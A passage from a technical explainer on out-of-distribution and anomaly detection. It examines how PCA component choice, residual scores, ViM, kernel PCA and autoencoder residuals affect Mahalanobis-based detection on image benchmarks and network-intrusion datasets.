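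3. Replace each input x with its coordinates yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ) along the first k directions.

These coordinates are the input's principal components. Developers often choose k so that the retained components account for a fixed share of the total variance, such as 99%.

Reducing 2,048 features to 50 components cuts the number of distinct entries in the covariance matrix from about 2.1 million to 1,275. The 500 images per class in CIFAR-100 would then provide about 20 values for each entry.

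Using fewer dimensions can also reduce noise in the distance. By the approximation given earlier, a shift of 8 standard deviations among 2,000 features gives an AUROC of 0.76. If 50 retained components contained the whole shift, the AUROC would be 0.999. If the shift were instead spread evenly over all 2,000 directions, the 50 components would contain only a fortieth of its squared length, and the AUROC would be 0.54. In this example, reduction helps only if the retained components contain more than about 17% of the squared shift. PCA does not ensure this, because it ranks directions by how much the training data vary along them.

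### Small variances and large anomalies

Suppose known inputs have two uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variances of 100 and 0.01. Keeping only the first component retains 99.99% of the variance. But the second feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a shift of 1 in that feature is ten standard deviations, and it can't be detected in the reduced data. The table gives squared Mahalanobis distances for three inputs.

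| Input | Both components | First only | Second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0.1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| (50, 0) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs is 5.99 for two components and 3.84 for one. The full distance rejects both unusual inputs, but if only one component is kept, whichever it is, one of those inputs lies exactly at the mean and is accepted.

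PCA also depends on units, unlike the Mahalanobis distance. Recording the duration of a network flow in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies its variance by a million, which could make duration the first component. Standardising every column to variance 1 prevents this, but PCA can still discard a direction in which an unusual flow stands out. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) includes a PCA method that standardises the columns and keeps only components with a variance above 1. Suppose the standardised numbers of outgoing packets and bytes have a correlation of 0.98. Their two components have variances of 1.98 and 0.02, so this rule discards the second. A flow that is half a standard deviation above average in packets and half below average in bytes looks ordinary in each column, but it is five standard deviations from the mean along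 the discarded component.

Keeping all the dimensions can also make anomalies harder to detect. In the same paper's simulations, irrelevant variables masked the anomalies even when the Mahalanobis distance used the true mean and covariance.

### High-variance and low-variance components

The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over all the principal components:

d²(x) = ∑ᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

Choosing components therefore means choosing which terms of this sum to keep. High-variance components reveal inputs that are extreme in a way that known inputs already vary, such as an unusually dark photograph in a collection with varied lighting. Low-variance components miss that photograph but reveal changes in something nearly constant among known inputs, which high-variance components miss. The full distance covers both but rises more steeply along low-variance directions (*Accurate and fast anomaly detection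 in industrial processes and IoT environments*, 2024).

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, compared two groups of principal components of a ResNet's 512 features, using CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknown data. The first nine components accounted for about 70% of the variance and gave an AUROC of 0.881. The other 503 gave 0.941, about the same as all 512 together (0.939).

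The reverse was true for classification. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with the first nine components, the same as with all of them, but only 20.5% accurate with the rest. Kamoi and Kobayashi call their choice of nine arbitrary, but the means of ten classes can differ in at most nine directions, which probably explains why nine were enough. A developer who checked only classification accuracy would conclude that the reduction had done no harm.

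A single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together detected house numbers just as well as one with a separate mean for each class. But house numbers look very different from animals and vehicles. For near OOD images, the evidence can support the opposite conclusion, as with the CIFAR-10 images that stood out only in the high-variance directions of a CIFAR-100 network.

Low-variance components have also worked well for detecting subtle defects. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof tested them in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured objects and surfaces. For each of 15 categories, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of normal images, taken from EfficientNet-B4, an image network trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for one level of the network and for the sum of the distances from all nine levels.

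| Components kept | Level 7 | All nine levels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 0.948 |
| Highest variance, 99% of the total | 0.934 | 0.896 |
| Highest variance, 95% of the total | 0.871 | 0.822 |
| Lowest variance, 1% of the total | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Lowest variance, 0.01% of the total | 0.896 | 0.940 |

With all nine levels, discarding 1% of the variance doubled the share of wrongly ranked pairs, from 5.2% to 10.4%. At level 7, the last row used about 16 components on average, compared with 272 original dimensions, so keeping low-variance components can make the model much smaller. The increase from 0.948 to 0.956 is too small to show that the low-variance components work better than the full set.

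Two studies of industrial images give a plausible reason for these results. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) explains that the first components mostly encode overall colour and texture, while small local defects appear mainly in the last ones. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) keeps the components with the smallest variance for the same reason.

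However, small variances are hard to estimate, so a detector that relies on them raises more false alarms if its threshold comes from the Gaussian model. Rippel and colleagues used the model to set thresholds for a smaller network, with a target false-alarm rate of 4.6%. The actual rate was 10.1% with high-variance components, 19.3% with all components and 29.8% with low-variance ones. The detector caught 71%, 84% and 89% of defects, respectively. Adding many altered copies of the training images had already improved these figures. Setting the threshold on held-out inputs would correct the false-alarm rate.

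In network-flow tables, some columns are exact sums of others. The lowest-variance components then reflect these sums, which also hold for attack traffic, so a detector that kept only those components would mostly measure rounding errors. Developers have to remove them first, and then work out which of the remaining low-variance components describe the traffic itself.

### Scoring the residual

A detector can also use the main subspace as a reference and measure how far an input lies outside it. If the columns of P are the k retained directions, the residual is:

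r(x) = ‖(I − PPᵀ)(x − μ)‖

In the example with variances of 100 and 0.01, the input (0, 1) has a residual of 1, ten times the typical size, while (50, 0) has a residual of 0. The score detects inputs that break the usual relationships between features, but misses extreme inputs that preserve those relationships.

*SubspaceAD* (2026) applies this idea to industrial inspection with very few normal images. It divides each image and several altered copies into patches and fits PCA to the patches' features. It keeps enough components to cover the vast majority of normal variation, treats the rest as noise, and uses the squared residual as the anomaly score.

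Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, the residual gives every discarded direction equal weight. Suppose two discarded directions have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.001. A deviation of 0.01 along the second is ten standard deviations, but it barely changes a residual that is normally about 0.1. The advantage of equal weighting is that the detector does not have to estimate those tiny variances.

The residual also depends on the length of the feature vector. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier explain that known inputs often have longer vectors than unknown ones, which makes their residuals larger. For example, a known input whose vector has length 20, with 10% of that length outside the subspace, has the same residual, 2, as an unknown input whose vector has length 8, with 25% outside. Dividing the residual by the vector's length separates the two inputs.

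Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the residual with the classifier's own output. In a network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 directions have no effect on the class scores, so a confidence score ignores any deviation along them. The residual can cover some of those directions, but it ignores how closely the input resembles each class. ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, treats the residual as the score of an extra "unknown" class:

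1. Multiply the residual by a constant α, chosen so that its average over the training data equals the average highest class score.
2. Add the result to the list of class scores fₖ(x).
3. Convert all the scores to probabilities, and use the probability of the extra class as the anomaly score.

ViM ranks inputs in the same order as α·r(x) − log ∑ₖ exp(fₖ(x)), the scaled residual plus the energy score. (ViM measures the residual from a slightly different origin, chosen to remove the constant terms from the class scores.) If the scaled residual is 10 and the logarithm is 12, the extra class gets a probability of 12%. Doubling the residual raises that probability to more than 99.9%.

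With a large ResNet-type network trained on ImageNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four collections of unknown images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. The residual alone detected textures well but was less effective on the nature photographs of iNaturalist. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the subtle differences between similar species, which a score computed without class information cannot capture.

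Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that their single-Gaussian Mahalanobis score complements ODIN, which uses the classifier's probabilities. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and Tiny ImageNet as the unknown data, the AUROC was 0.682 for ODIN, 0.741 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.863 for the two combined. None of the three had been tuned on Tiny ImageNet.

But combining scores does not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues found that combined scores such as ViM helped many networks detect textures but did not consistently beat simpler scores on other collections. When vision transformers had to detect the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, ViM performed about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance or worse. Combining scores also cannot help when an unknown input has ordinary features and the network classifies it confidently.

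### Kernel components

PCA fits a flat subspace, while real data may lie along a curve. If known inputs form a ring in two dimensions, both components have the same variance, so variance gives no basis for dropping either. An unknown input in the empty centre would have a residual of 0 and a Mahalanobis distance of 0.

Kernel PCA can detect such an input. It replaces the inner products in ordinary PCA with a similarity measure, such as:

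k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²))

Kernel PCA is equivalent to running PCA in a space with many more dimensions, where a flat subspace can follow a curve in the original space. The detector uses the reconstruction error in the higher-dimensional space as its score. If the known inputs form a ring, its centre gets a large error when the kernel width σ is suitable, because the centre is unlike any known input. If σ is too large, the error at the centre becomes too small to reveal the gap.

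The version of kernel reconstruction error that Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tested first rescales every feature vector to length 1, so it cannot detect an input whose feature vector is unusual only in length. Without an approximation, it also requires a lot of computation, since comparing all pairs of 50,000 training images means calculating 2.5 billion similarities. In their tests, it was consistently among the best scores for a vision transformer but not for a VGG-13, an older type of image network.

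### An autoencoder's code and its errors

An autoencoder offers two scores, a density fitted to its compressed code and its reconstruction error. The density can detect inputs whose overall content is unusual, but it misses any detail that the encoder leaves out, such as a faint scratch. The reconstruction error can detect the scratch if the decoder fails to reproduce it, but it misses an anomaly that the decoder rebuilds accurately, like the textures that the diffusion model restored. The error can also be high for a normal input with a lot of fine detail. An autoencoder with only linear layers, trained to minimise squared error, learns the same subspace as PCA, so its reconstruction error is the PCA residual.

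On MVTec-AD, Rippel and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on normal images. Its reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.788, or 0.818 when they looked for connected regions of high error. The Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features had an AUROC of 0.952. Only the pretrained network had learned from ImageNet, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice of score.

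Adding up the errors also discards how they are spread across columns, so two network flows can have the same total even though one has small errors in forty columns and the other has a large error in just one. Lewandowski (2023), in *Using Autoencoder Feature Residuals to Improve Network Intrusion Detection*, keeps the error in each column and gives these residuals to another classifier. Residuals are mostly close to zero for benign flows and larger for attacks. The table shows some of the best results, measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of attacks detected.

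| Classifier | Dataset | Original columns | Residual features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | CICIDS2017, Wednesday | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| Multilayer perceptron | UNSW-NB15, flow version | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| One-class SVM | BoT-IoT | 0.793 | 0.934 |
| Local outlier factor | ToN-IoT | 0.758 | 0.936 |
| Isolation forest | ToN-IoT | 0.393 | 0.770 |

The last three rows are more relevant to unknown attacks, because those detectors learn from one class of traffic and do not need labelled attacks. These rows also show the largest gains. Since the residuals are computed entirely from the original columns and the trained autoencoder, they probably help by making existing differences easier for a simple detector to use.

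Lewandowski also used autoencoders to estimate how many dimensions a network's traffic occupies. This worked well for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which affect the whole network, but less well for subtler ones.

### Selecting components with knowledge of the unknown inputs

Li and colleagues measured how much a good choice of principal components would improve the Mahalanobis detector. Using two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, they ran PCA on the features of known and unknown images together. For each collection of unknown images, they kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap between the detector and a linear classifier trained on both known and unknown features.

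A developer could not make this choice in practice, because it uses the unknown images both to find the components and to decide how many to keep. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that improved detection of ImageNet-OOD also made detection of textures and iNaturalist images considerably worse.

This experiment kept high-variance components, which is compatible with the success of low-variance ones because a component can have a high variance in the mixture and a low one among known inputs. For example, if known inputs have a variance of 1 in some direction and unknown inputs are shifted by 4, the variance in an equal mixture is 5. Including the unknown images therefore moves useful directions up the ranking by variance.

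Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that a simple PCA projection, fitted only to known images, improved several detectors. They projected each feature vector onto the principal subspace, mapped it back to its original number of dimensions, and computed the usual scores from the result. They tried one subspace for all the data and a separate subspace for each class. The shared subspace generally helped the convolutional networks, while the subspace of the predicted class helped the fine-tuned vision transformers.

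These findings are compatible, partly because projection affects different scores differently. Suppose a known image has a class score of 8 that comes entirely from the main subspace, and an unknown image has a score of 9, of which 4 comes from outside it. Projection leaves the known image's score at 8 and reduces the unknown image's to 5, so a confidence-based detector now ranks them correctly. The same projection would remove all the evidence that a residual score uses, and any evidence that the Mahalanobis distance would have drawn from the discarded directions.

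The two studies also tested different things. Li and colleagues showed that a fixed projection can improve the average result and still be a poor choice for a particular kind of unknown input. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier used metrics that reward a detector for rejecting wrong answers on known classes as well as unknown inputs. Removing directions that do not help to distinguish the classes could make a detector better at rejecting wrong answers without making it better at rejecting unknown inputs.

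### Overlap and rare classes

Reducing the number of dimensions cannot remove overlap between classes. Two inputs with the same features also have the same components, so no choice of components would have separated the dogs from the cats in the three-class network described earlier. When the covariance matrix is known exactly, a linear projection cannot increase the Mahalanobis distance between two class means.

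A projection can also create overlap. Suppose two equally common classes each have a variance of 100 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second, and their means differ by 1 in the second feature. The means are ten standard deviations apart in that feature, so the classes are almost perfectly separable. But the first principal component accounts for 99.7% of the pooled variance, and keeping only that component makes the two classes identical. An unknown class can merge with a known one in the same way.

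Imbalance makes this more likely for rare classes. If a class makes up a share π of the data and its mean is δ away from the mean of the rest, the difference adds π(1 − π)δ² to the pooled variance along the line between the two means. For the earlier classes centred at 0 and 6, this term is 9 when they are equally common but only 0.36 when the mix is 99 to 1. The total variance in that direction is then 1.36, so any irrelevant direction in which the common class has a variance of 2 ranks higher.

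The effect is extreme in CICIDS2017, where 36 of about 2.8 million flows are infiltration attacks. Even if those flows were 100 standard deviations from the rest in some column, they would raise that column's variance by only about 13%. With ten components, the infiltration covariance matrix would have 55 distinct entries, few enough to estimate from the 360 values in the 36 flows. But components fitted to the pooled data would mostly describe benign traffic.

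Giving every class equal weight in the PCA reduces the bias towards common classes, but a handful of unrepresentative samples can then influence the components as much as thousands of others. Fitting a separate subspace to each class is difficult because rare classes have too little data. The rarest class in CIFAR100-LT has five training images, which define at most four directions. If the class varied equally in 512 directions, those four would cover less than 1% of its variation, and a residual score would count almost all of a new image's normal variation as evidence that it was unknown.
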